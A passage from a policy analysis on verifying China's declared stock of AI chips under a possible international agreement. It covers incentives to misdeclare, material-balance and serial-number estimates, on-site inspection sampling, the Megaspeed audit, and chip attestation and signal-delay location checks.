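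Beijing cannot, however, protect companies that report smuggled chips from US penalties. Reporting exposes a company's supplier, and the company itself may be sanctioned or lose future deliveries. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025, plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, and would have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money, according to 정. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments after the US restrictions of November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A buyer who depends on such a partner for chips and spare parts has good reason not to draw attention to that partner.

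An amnesty would therefore work much better if the US government joined it. Washington could promise not to use the declaration to prosecute or sanction anyone for chips that reached China before the baseline date. This would be a significant concession, because prosecutors would give up some of their best leads and many in Congress would see it as a reward for smuggling. A narrower promise that protected the Chinese holders but not the foreign suppliers would be easier to defend in Washington, but holders who wanted to protect their suppliers would still not declare their chips.

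### Reasons to declare too little

The Chinese government may also have its own reasons to make a false declaration, the simplest being to keep a hidden reserve. Suppose China has 2.5 million H100e and the agreement caps its stock at 3 million. If it declares only 2 million, it can openly add 1 million and end up with 3.5 million. An amnesty would not prevent this, because the government itself would be hiding the chips. Only the risk of being discovered and losing the agreement would deter it.

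Secrecy about military sites is a more defensible motive. A list of locations would help anyone planning an attack. Article XII of the MIRI draft adds to this worry because it allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware when there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Confidential filing would only partly help, because China most wants to hide these sites from the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments build up to a treaty in stages, one of which includes annual confidential disclosures of important AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. China could perhaps start with a total for its military chips and reveal the locations later, once inspections of civilian sites had gone well.

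Beijing may also be unwilling to admit to smuggling. Article V does not require a state to explain how it obtained its chips, but Nvidia has never had permission to sell the B200 in China, so any B200 on the list would show that someone had evaded the controls. The two governments could agree beforehand that listing a chip is not an admission about how it was obtained. Without that agreement, China might leave out its B200s and B300s, which are among the most powerful chips it has.

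### Reasons to declare too much

If each side's quota depends on its declaration, China gains by overstating its stock. Suppose China has 2.5 million H100e and the agreement allows each country 120% of what it declares. An honest declaration would entitle China to 3 million, but a false declaration of 3 million would entitle it to 3.6 million. Officials may also be used to overstating capacity. MIIT wants China to have 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), so a province that reports rapid growth looks successful.

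Inspectors can catch exaggeration more easily than concealment, because they can ask to see the declared chips. China could show them broken chips or dummy servers, but it would have to do so on a large scale. Negotiators could also remove the incentive to exaggerate by fixing quotas before anyone declares their chips, or by giving credit only for chips that inspectors have seen running.

A government could combine both kinds of lie by listing broken A100s as working and leaving out B200s with the same combined computing power, so that the total would look right. Checking serial numbers and testing a sample of the listed chips might expose the broken A100s, but it wouldn't reveal the B200s.

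If China declared its count first, the United States could adjust its own figure in response, and Beijing would have revealed its weaknesses for nothing in return. The two governments could avoid this by declaring simultaneously. Each would deposit a sealed list with a third party on the same day, and the third party would open both together. This would prevent either side from tailoring its list to the other's, though either could still submit a false list.

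Both governments would also need a period to correct their lists without penalty, since states have miscounted even their own weapons material. Otherwise, an official who found a forgotten warehouse of chips two months after the declaration might not report it.

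## Testing the declared total against outside records

Before inspectors visit a single data centre, the other side can estimate how many chips China should have and compare the result with the declaration. The tool for this is a material balance, an account of everything that entered the stock and everything that left it:

*expected stock = lawful imports + smuggled chips + domestic output − exports − retired chips*

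ChinaTalk's estimates supply the first three terms:

| Source | Median H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 | |

Exports are negligible. Epoch AI knows of reports that Huawei has offered a few thousand Ascends to foreign customers, and even 3,000 910Cs would equal only about 2,300 H100e. Retired chips matter more, but nobody has good figures for them, and ChinaTalk subtracts none. If a tenth of the chips had failed, the expected stock would fall from 1.8 million to about 1.6 million.

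Adding the low ends and the high ends of the three ranges gives 1.1 million to 3.0 million H100e, but the true total would reach either extreme only if all three estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a better approximation is to square the distance from each estimate's median to the end of its range, add the three squares and take the square root. On the low side, distances of 65,000, 258,500 and 344,000 combine to 435,000. On the high side, 110,000, 893,000 and 196,000 combine to 921,000. Measured from the sum of the medians, these distances put the expected stock between about 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100e.

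ChinaTalk seems to have used the simpler method of adding the low ends and the high ends of its four ranges. The sums are 1.75 million and 4.8 million, and its headline range, which includes chips rented abroad, is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That 90% range is therefore probably wider than it needs to be.

These figures describe the stock at about the end of 2025, though for several of the smaller Chinese makers they stop in June of that year. By the end of 2026, lawful imports on the mainland come to about 500,000 H100e and Chinese-made chips to 1.7 million to 1.9 million. Smuggled chips could add anywhere from 452,000, ChinaTalk's figure, to about 1.1 million if smugglers kept up the pace that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The total is 2.7 million to 3.5 million H100e, not counting the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. The official Chinese total is on course for about 3.0 million.

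### A declaration of 1.5 million

Suppose China declares 1.5 million H100e as of 31 December 2025. This is 316,000 below the expected stock but inside the range. The declaration could easily be true if smugglers brought in 200,000 H100e instead of 452,000 and another 64,000 had burned out. But China might also have the expected 1.8 million and be hiding 316,000, or have 2.7 million and be hiding 1.2 million. Either total would fit the estimates too.

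A declared total inside the range is weak evidence of honesty because the range is wide and because Chinese officials can read the same estimates and pick a number that fits. If the three errors are independent, the chance that China really had 1.5 million or less is roughly one in ten. It rises to about one in four if a tenth of the chips had failed. These odds justify asking questions, but they are too weak to support an accusation of cheating.

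The result also depends on which smuggling estimate the analyst uses. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using it raises the expected stock to about 2.0 million H100e and the combined range to between 1.5 million and 3.0 million, which would put the declared total at the very bottom of the combined range.

A balance for each source is more informative than one for the total. Suppose the 1.5 million H100e consists of 450,000 from lawfully imported chips, 850,000 from Chinese-made chips and 200,000 from smuggled chips. The first two numbers are close to the estimates, so four-fifths of the gap comes from smuggled chips. China would not have to label any chips as smuggled, because a chip's model usually shows whether it was. For example, Nvidia sold the H20 lawfully in China but never the B200.

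The balance is most useful for detecting a very low declaration. A total of 800,000 H100e would be less than the estimated domestic output alone, and no plausible failure rate would explain the shortfall.

### An estimate from workloads

For a second ChinaTalk estimate, Nick Corvino added up the work that China's AI systems do and calculated how many chips it would take. He and the colleague who made the first estimate did not see each other's numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

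Corvino's calculation has four steps:

- Running finished models keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Business customers account for 50,000 of these, recommendation systems for 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses for 45,000, the number Corvino trusts least. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. The work therefore takes about 431,000 H100e.
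- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs another 128,000.
- Together this makes a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divides by that to get 2.8 million.

Corvino says the total is very sensitive to the share assumed to be in use. At 30% it would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The 20% Corvino used came from conversations and from the range that others propose. Two estimates this uncertain could easily agree by chance. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described them as converging on 2.5 million to 2.8 million H100e, but that range is far narrower than either method can support.

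The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The minimum of 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle at night or between training runs. If 20% is the share of all chips at work at a given moment, Corvino should have divided the average workload by 20% instead. That workload is 237,000 H100e for running models plus 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year), which gives a total of about 1.4 million, half the published figure. If 20% instead means the share of chips installed and available, it seems too low for a country where buyers pay triple the earlier price for a server.

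The agreement also does not test the figure of 1.8 million H100e on Chinese soil. Chinese companies run some of their work on chips abroad, so the workload estimate has to be compared with the larger total that includes rented chips. If inspectors subtracted the work done abroad, they could still use the minimum to check for an absurdly low declaration. But they would learn little about a secret military cluster, because its work would leave no public trace to count.

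### Which records would help most

Better records could narrow the range of the material balance, some far more than others. The table below recalculates the range for the total, assuming that one term is known exactly from records and equals ChinaTalk's median.

| Term settled by records | Range for the total (H100e) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 to 2.74 million | 1.36 million |
| Lawful imports | 1.39 to 2.73 million | 1.34 million |
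| Domestic output | 1.55 to 2.72 million | 1.17 million |
| Smuggled chips | 1.47 to 2.04 million | 0.57 million |

Lawful sales are the easiest to document, but perfect records of them would hardly change the range of estimates, because analysts already know those sales fairly well. Determining how many chips were smuggled would narrow the range by more than half.

The records are divided between the two sides:

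| Record | Who has it | Question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and buyers of Nvidia chips and servers | Nvidia and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro | Which chips went to China or to known front companies |
| Wafers made for Huawei's shell companies | TSMC | How many foreign dies Huawei received |
| Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory | Samsung, other suppliers and their distributors | How many chips Huawei had memory for |
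| Wafer logs | SMIC | How many dies China made itself |
| Packaging and final test logs | Packaging plants in China and Huawei | How many finished chips worked, and their serial numbers |

TSMC's records could quickly settle whether Huawei obtained 2 million dies from it or 2.9 million. The extra 900,000 dies would be enough to attempt 450,000 910Cs, which would provide about 280,000 H100e if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC knows how many wafers it shipped, and a Chinese packaging plant should have a record of the dies it received. The plant could alter its own log to hide chips, but not TSMC's records in Taiwan.

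There are no foreign records of chips made entirely in China. Outside records are therefore much better for the chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 than for those it makes now, and they will cover a smaller share of the stock with each year an agreement is delayed.

Both sides would have to disclose sensitive information. US officials could learn SMIC's yields from its logs and use them to judge how well export controls work and where to tighten them. Some of the American serial numbers would come from criminal investigations and informants, so sharing the list might expose the informants. TSMC and Samsung would have to hand over customer records, including some for sales that US prosecutors might want to investigate, and the US government cannot order the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to release those records.

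China should deposit its sealed list with a third party before anyone compares it with foreign records. If the United States first showed China every serial number it knew, China could declare only those chips. After the deposit, the third party could tell the two governments how many entries match without giving either side the other's full list.

### Factory visits

Officials could check Chinese production records by visiting the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that chip factories register with a central verifier and accept inspectors and cameras. The inspectors would interview employees, audit inventories, and check that a factory has the capacity it claims and is not making or shipping chips without permission. The paper also proposes that companies document every transfer of chips and components along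 the supply chain.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, six of the eight proposals they compared would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections. They consider factory inspections highly feasible within a year. However, they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

These proposals are mainly meant to track new chips. For a baseline, inspectors would have to reconstruct past production. They might choose a month in 2025 and follow its wafers through each company's records. Suppose SMIC's log lists 1,000 Ascend wafers that month. At 80 dies a wafer and an illustrative yield of 18%, they would supply 14,400 good dies, enough to attempt 7,200 two-die chips. If 80% of packages worked, Huawei's test log should list about 5,760 chips. If it lists only 4,000, inspectors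 would need an explanation for the other 1,760.

The explanation might well be true, because the yield could have been worse that month. Inspectors could watch production for a few weeks to measure the factory's current yield, but yields usually improve with practice, so a better result in 2027 would not prove that the 2025 figure was false. Most of the rejected dies would be gone by then. Interviews might help more. A false account of a month's production has to match the records of a foundry, a packaging plant and a server maker, and many people at each would know what had happened. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, although Chinese engineers would take a serious risk by talking to foreign inspectors.

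### Tracing the rest of the world's chips

Factory records in China cannot show how many chips were smuggled in, because other companies made those chips abroad. One way to estimate the number is to find out who owns the chips everywhere else and see how many are left.

Epoch AI has done a rough version of this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them, though Epoch AI's totals are in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknown ones. Smuggled chips would be in that last group, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of it.

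The 20.2 million is an incomplete world total because Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

"Traced" is also a strong word for Epoch AI's method, which did not follow individual chips. Epoch AI started with statements by Nvidia executives that the largest cloud companies buy about half of Nvidia's data-centre products, and used analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to divide that half among them. The evidence is more direct for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, because it has published how many it runs. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia did not credit its largest customers with chips that were diverted to China. This seems reasonable, since most known smuggling went through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

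Ownership data cannot show where a chip is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover locations or correct for the weeks or months between a chip's sale and its installation. It also omits chips that manufacturers have not yet sold, and Nvidia's inventory alone was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI (2026) updated its data twice in April 2026. It first corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated the group of other owners, and the world total, by about 1 million H100e. Two weeks later, it added its estimates of smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say when they took their numbers. If they used the uncorrected version, the correction would shrink the group of other owners from 3.36 million to about 2.4 million H100e. The double count was larger than most estimates of all the chips smuggled into China, so public data are not yet precise enough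 for elimination to work.

The ownership estimates still end with 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power five leading AI developers use. Those estimates do not help find missing chips, because developers rent much of the computing power they use.

Governments could get much better data than Epoch AI has by asking chip owners directly. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the computing power in its data at the end of 2025. If they handed over their chips' serial numbers, investigators could rule out most of the world's stock within weeks. The remaining chips would belong to many smaller owners in many countries and would take far longer to check.

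### Chip registries and serial numbers

A registry would make this kind of search routine. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record every transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In a second phase, each company that handles a chip would sign for it, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if it disappeared. Auditors would visit randomly chosen factories, sellers and data centres to check the registry.

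Belfield's six companies would be a good start for a process of elimination but a poor basis for counting China's chips. None of them is Chinese, and none is a server maker like Super Micro, whose sales allegedly supplied the largest known smuggling scheme. Scher and Thiergart would require owners and data centre operators to register each chip and its location and to update the entry at every sale. Either registry would begin with the chips that people report on the first day, so it could not reconstruct the earlier sales of a server that had already changed hands four times.

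Once China had declared its chips' serial numbers, investigators could compare them with the numbers from Nvidia, server makers and court cases. A number on both lists is good evidence that China declared a real chip. If Nvidia's records include an H20 that China did not declare, the chip may have failed or left the country, or somebody may be hiding it. Investigators can start by asking the first buyer. If China declares an H100 that Nvidia's records place in Malaysia, China has probably been honest about a chip that was smuggled out of Malaysia. A declared number that Nvidia never issued is either a mistake or made up.

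Serial numbers are weak evidence of a chip's identity because labels are easy to forge. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not hold up against a determined state. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, or by tiny manufacturing differences that serve as an electronic fingerprint. The H100 already contains such a key, but it is unclear whether a state with physical access could extract it. Scher and Thiergart expect secure identification to take one to three years, and it might require new chips or changes to existing ones. Inspectors checking existing chips would therefore have to rely mostly on serial numbers.

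The Megaspeed case shows why a gap between records and a count should be interpreted cautiously. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspection found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located nearly all the rest. Whether or not Nvidia is right, the comparison could only identify a discrepancy, and people had to look for the chips.

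### Estimating omissions from two lists

Investigators can also use serial numbers to estimate how many chips are missing from the declaration, including chips none of them has heard of. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They tag some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose China declares 2 million chips of all models. Separately, investigators have collected 1,000 serial numbers of chips they know to be in China, from invoices, photographs and seized sales records. They find 900 of the 1,000 in the declaration. If those 1,000 are typical of all chips in China, the declaration is about 90% complete, and the full stock is

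*declared chips × known chips ÷ matches = 2,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 2,220,000*

If a declaration of 2 million chips included 900 of 1,000 chips sampled from outside records, it would be about 90% complete and would omit about 220,000 chips. Sampling error would add little uncertainty, putting completeness between about 88% and 92% and the total stock between 2.17 million and 2.27 million. Some of the 100 sampled chips missing from the declaration may have failed. If 30 had, the declaration would include 900 of 970 working chips, or 93%.

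This depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that a chip China left out is as likely to turn up in the investigators' evidence as one it declared. That may be roughly true of chips left out by mistake, but it isn't true of chips hidden deliberately, because someone who keeps a chip off the declaration will also try to keep it out of invoices, photographs and gossip. The investigators' 1,000 chips will then come mostly from ordinary data centres, which China has declared, and the declaration will look more complete than it is.

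The size of the error depends on how much harder hidden chips are to find than declared ones. In every row of this table, China declares 2 million chips, and 900 of the 1,000 chips investigators find are on its list.

| Hidden chips are | Undeclared chips | Full stock | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy to find as declared ones | 220,000 | 2.22 million | 90% |
| Twice as hard to find | 440,000 | 2.44 million | 82% |
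| Five times as hard | 1.11 million | 3.11 million | 64% |
| Ten times as hard | 2.22 million | 4.22 million | 47% |

Investigators could not tell from the match rate which row of the table applied. Even if they found all 1,000 of their chips on the declaration, they could not rule out a hidden stock, because China might have learned which serial numbers they had, for example from published indictments, and made sure to include them. Serial numbers that have never appeared in public are therefore the most valuable for this test.

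The bias can also make the list look less complete than it is. Most of the serial numbers the United States holds might come from smuggling cases, and Chinese owners have particular reasons not to report smuggled chips. If only 600 of 1,000 smuggled chips appeared on the list, it would be wrong to conclude that China had also left out 40% of its H20s and Ascends. Investigators should make a separate estimate for each type of chip.

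Some of the same chips probably appear in both of Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling, so the two estimates are not independent. Nobody can measure the overlap because the reports rarely include serial numbers.

Random selection solves the problem when there is a complete list of chips to draw from. Nvidia could draw 1,000 serial numbers at random from all the H20s it made for China. Every H20 would have the same chance of selection, hidden or not, so the share of sampled numbers that appear on the declaration would fairly measure its completeness, apart from chips that had failed or left the country. For Ascends, the complete list would be Huawei's test log, which China controls. No such list exists for smuggled chips, so investigators must rely on whatever serial numbers they find, and the estimate of missing chips is best treated as a minimum.

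## Counting the chips at declared sites

Sales records can show that Nvidia once made a chip with a certain serial number, but inspectors must visit the site to confirm that the chip is in the rack where China says it is. Scher and Thiergart consider such visits feasible immediately, because inspectors need access to the buildings but no new technology. The visits test the declaration's correctness but cannot reveal sites missing from it.

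### An inspection, step by step

A hypothetical data centre in Guizhou declares 8,000 H800s in 1,000 servers. Before the inspectors arrive, China gives them a list of every chip at the site, with serial numbers and rack positions, and a floor plan that includes storerooms, workshops and loading bays. The list has to be final before anyone chooses which chips to check, or the site manager could correct only the entries in the sample. On arrival, the inspectors measure the building against the plan, because a room missing from the plan is an obvious place to hide undeclared chips.

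Nothing that contains a chip may enter or leave the site until the count is over. Inspectors watch the loading bays, and technicians put broken chips in a locked cage instead of sending them for repair.

Two people could probably walk past all 1,000 servers in a day and compare the labels with the list. This would reveal missing servers but not chips missing from inside them, so the inspectors also open a random sample of servers. Both sides should help to choose the sample. For example, each side could seal a secret number in an envelope, and they could then open both envelopes and use the sum to start a random number generator, so that neither controls the result. The operator's technicians then shut down and open each selected server, and the inspectors read the serial numbers on the chips.

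Labels are easy to copy, so the inspectors also test the chips' speed. One test is to multiply two tables of random numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, which takes about 8.8 trillion operations. At its rated 16-bit speed, an H800 finishes in about 9 milliseconds, an A800 in 28 and an H20 in 59. Real chips run somewhat below their rated speeds, but the gaps are wide enough to tell these models apart. The inspectors must first disconnect the server from its network, or a faster machine elsewhere could do the work.

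A slow chip cannot pass this test as a fast one, but a state that wanted to understate its computing power could list a B200 as an H800 and easily limit its speed. Inspectors should therefore also look at some of the chips with the heat sink removed. The B200 has two large processor dies side by side, and the H800 has one.

Finally, the inspectors fit seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart say the cameras are mainly meant to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Seals on every server would be a nuisance, because if 5% of the chips failed each year, technicians at this site would have to break about eight seals a week. Cameras at the doors, seals on unused rooms, and the locked cage for broken chips would interfere less with the work.

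### Freezing all the sites together

Accurate counts at each site can still add up to a false total. Suppose China declares 8,000 chips at each of three sites but owns only 16,000. Inspectors visit Guizhou on Monday, a second site on Wednesday and a third the following Monday. If China moves the Guizhou chips to the third site before inspectors arrive there, all three counts will match the declaration. A server with eight of these chips weighs around 130 kilograms, so the whole load would weigh about 130 tonnes, which a small convoy of trucks could carry.

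Moving undeclared chips can also hide them. After inspectors finish with one building, the chips can be moved there while the inspectors search elsewhere.

The remedy is to stop movement at every declared site at the same hour and then count the chips, over several weeks if necessary. Putting a team of six at each of the 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips would take 312 inspectors. Putting teams of that size at all 1,129 facilities on the Chinese government's monitoring platform would take nearly 6,800.

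Auditors could check the smaller sites by video until a team arrives. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) considers walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera remotely. These cost less than a visit but are easier to stage, and an operator could even generate the video with AI. The auditor can make staging harder by asking the person filming to do unexpected things, such as unplugging a particular cable, but video from a small site is still weaker evidence than a guarded door.

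Serial numbers provide a partial safeguard when a freeze fails, because the same number should not appear at two sites. Inspectors are more likely to notice a duplicate if they read more chips. If they read 300 of the 8,000 chips at each site and all the Guizhou chips had moved to the third site, about 11 would appear in both samples. If only 1,000 had moved, the chance of finding no match would be roughly one in four. Software can report every serial number at a site within minutes, which would solve this problem if inspectors could trust the operator's software.

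### How many chips to open

Random sampling works because a cheat cannot know which entries the inspectors will check. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *D* the number of false entries among them and *n* the number of chips that inspectors check. Each false entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*D*</sup>. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives

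*n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)*

The table shows the result for 100,000 declared chips and a β of 5%, which means a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry.

| False entries | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,900 |

Inspectors need fewer checks to detect a large fraud than a small one. When *D* is large, the formula comes to about three times *N*/*D*, so the number of checks depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the length of the list. If 1% of the entries on a national list of 2 million chips were false, or 20,000 entries, about 300 checks would also be enough to detect the fraud, provided inspectors drew them from the whole country. If only 1,000 entries were false, they would need about 6,000 checks.

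The formula assumes that every entry is equally likely to be chosen, that nobody can repair a false entry after the draw, and that inspectors always recognise a false chip when they examine one. If they recognised only half the false chips they examined, they would need 600 checks instead of 300.

It also assumes that inspectors choose chips one at a time, but they open servers, most of which hold eight. If the 1,000 false chips are in 125 fake servers, inspectors who open 38 servers have a 68% chance of missing all of them, even though they check more than 300 chips. Every chip in a fake server is fake, so inspectors learn little more from checking all eight than from checking one. They should instead sample by server, opening about 300 of the 12,500, though they need to test only one or two chips in each.

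At half an hour per server, ten teams could open 300 servers in about two working days. Only those 300, or 2.4% of the total, would have to be shut down, and not all at once.

Each chip model needs its own sample. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips are B200s, a general sample of 300 will contain only about 30 of them. If 100 of the B200s are false, that sample will miss all of the false ones about three times in four. Detecting false B200s when they make up 1% of the B200s takes nearly 300 checks of B200s alone.

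If a list of 100,000 chips had 1,000 or more false entries, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one, but a sample with no errors could still miss a smaller number. Real samples will often contain an error or two, such as a mistyped serial number. One wrong entry in 300 suggests about 330 on the whole list, but the true number could easily be as high as 1,600. The calculation doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. And because inspectors draw the sample from China's declaration, a sample of any size will miss chips that China left off it.

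### The Megaspeed audit

Nvidia's audit of the Singapore company Megaspeed is the closest thing to a real test of such a count. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's declared data-centre capacity looked too small for that many chips.

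According to Grunewald, Nvidia carried out the audit in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Most of the missing 50,000 were probably Blackwells. Crypto News Navigator reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwells but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them on their visits. These figures are consistent if "more than half" refers to the value of the imports, since Blackwells cost more. If it refers to the number of chips, Nvidia could have found only a few thousand Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older chips, which is too few to make 86,000.

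Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. Grunewald notes that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). But Huang told the Senate on 3 December that some of the equipment was still in boxes and that Megaspeed had resisted when Nvidia wanted to examine certain units. After that resistance, Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to the company in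 June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang could not say whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns at the time. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

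Nvidia may well be right that the chips are all there, but the way the audit was done makes this hard to verify. Boxed servers in a warehouse would explain the shortfall, since auditors who visit only data centres will miss them. However, Nvidia visited the extra warehouses after its first count, and there is no public evidence that anyone stopped chips from entering or leaving the sites in between. Some chips could have been moved and counted twice, or brought back from elsewhere. Boxed chips are also harder to check, because inspectors have to unpack, install and power them before testing them. A full list of serial numbers, with the place and date where Nvidia saw each one, would settle most of these doubts.

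### What a treaty inspector could demand

Nvidia could see only what its customer agreed to show, and the worst penalty it could impose was to stop selling. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found further imports after the point at which Nvidia says it cut the company off. These chips may have come through server makers or from orders already under way.

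Vendors also make poor auditors because they profit from the sales they are checking. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). If the later charges against Super Micro's co-founder and its Taiwan manager are true, one of the two companies Nvidia asked had its own people involved in diverting servers.

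Smugglers have shown inspectors dummy machines and duplicated serial numbers. A visitor who counts cases and photographs labels can miss both, so an inspector needs the right to open a machine of their own choosing and run it. An agreement could grant several other powers that Nvidia lacks:

- to arrive at short notice and enter every room on a declared site, including warehouses
- to stop all movement of chips, at all sites, during the count
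- to interview technicians and read customs, tax and maintenance records
- to leave seals and cameras behind
- to take a few chips away for destructive examination, with compensation for the owner

An agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or let the other side presume that the refusal hides one, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. When Megaspeed resisted, Nvidia could draw its own conclusions but could not make anyone open the boxes.

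### Electronic identity checks

Some chips can prove electronically what they are. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell chip contains a private key, a secret number that Nvidia builds in during manufacture and that never leaves the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses the key to sign a report on its own state, and anyone with the matching certificate can confirm the signature without learning the key.

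Nvidia offers the check through Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program collects a signed report from every chip and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia compares the report with the values expected for an unaltered chip and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats the check daily or on demand.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with that key produced the report and that its built-in software is unmodified. This is much better evidence than a label, and it lets inspectors avoid double counting by counting each key once, even if several sites claim it. But a pass does not show that the chip is in the server being inspected, since the server could forward the request to a chip elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would still have to disconnect the server from the network and run the check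 on the spot.

Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would exclude nearly every Nvidia chip that China bought lawfully, including the H800 and H20, which are Hoppers. Inspectors could probably still check Hoppers one at a time with Nvidia's separate software tools, provided Nvidia left attestation working in the versions it made for China, because the process for checking a single Blackwell is identical to that for a Hopper, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Fleet Intelligence does not support the A100 or A800, which belong to the older Ampere generation.

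Nvidia's system cannot verify Huawei's chips either. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 1.8 million H100e of AI chips, including about 340,000 H100e of H800s and H20s and 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Even if all the smuggled chips were Hoppers and Blackwells, the system would cover at most 44% of the total, and that share will shrink as Huawei's output grows. Huawei could build similar keys into future chips, but American inspectors would have to trust Huawei to issue each key only once.

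### Checking location by signal delay

The timing of a signed reply can also put an upper limit on a chip's distance from the server that sent the request. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of the request cannot be more than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Johor is close enough to a server in Singapore to reply that quickly. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so only a quick reply is good evidence of how far away the chip is.

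Knowing roughly where a chip is may be enough for export controls, since the main question is whether it is in China. A baseline requires a more precise location. A trusted server in Guiyang could confirm that a chip is somewhere around the city, but not whether it is in the declared building or in a warehouse across the road. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision, because a state could confirm that it has a chip without revealing the exact site. They also warn that if someone extracts a chip's private key, another device could answer in its place, making the chip appear to be where that device is.

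Chips that are switched off do not respond. Avellar notes that the method gives little information about chips in transit or storage, and suggests using it as a cheap first check that triggers a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. That would suit the period after the baseline, once inspectors know which chips should respond. It would help little with the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, or with any chip whose owner never enrolled it.

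### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

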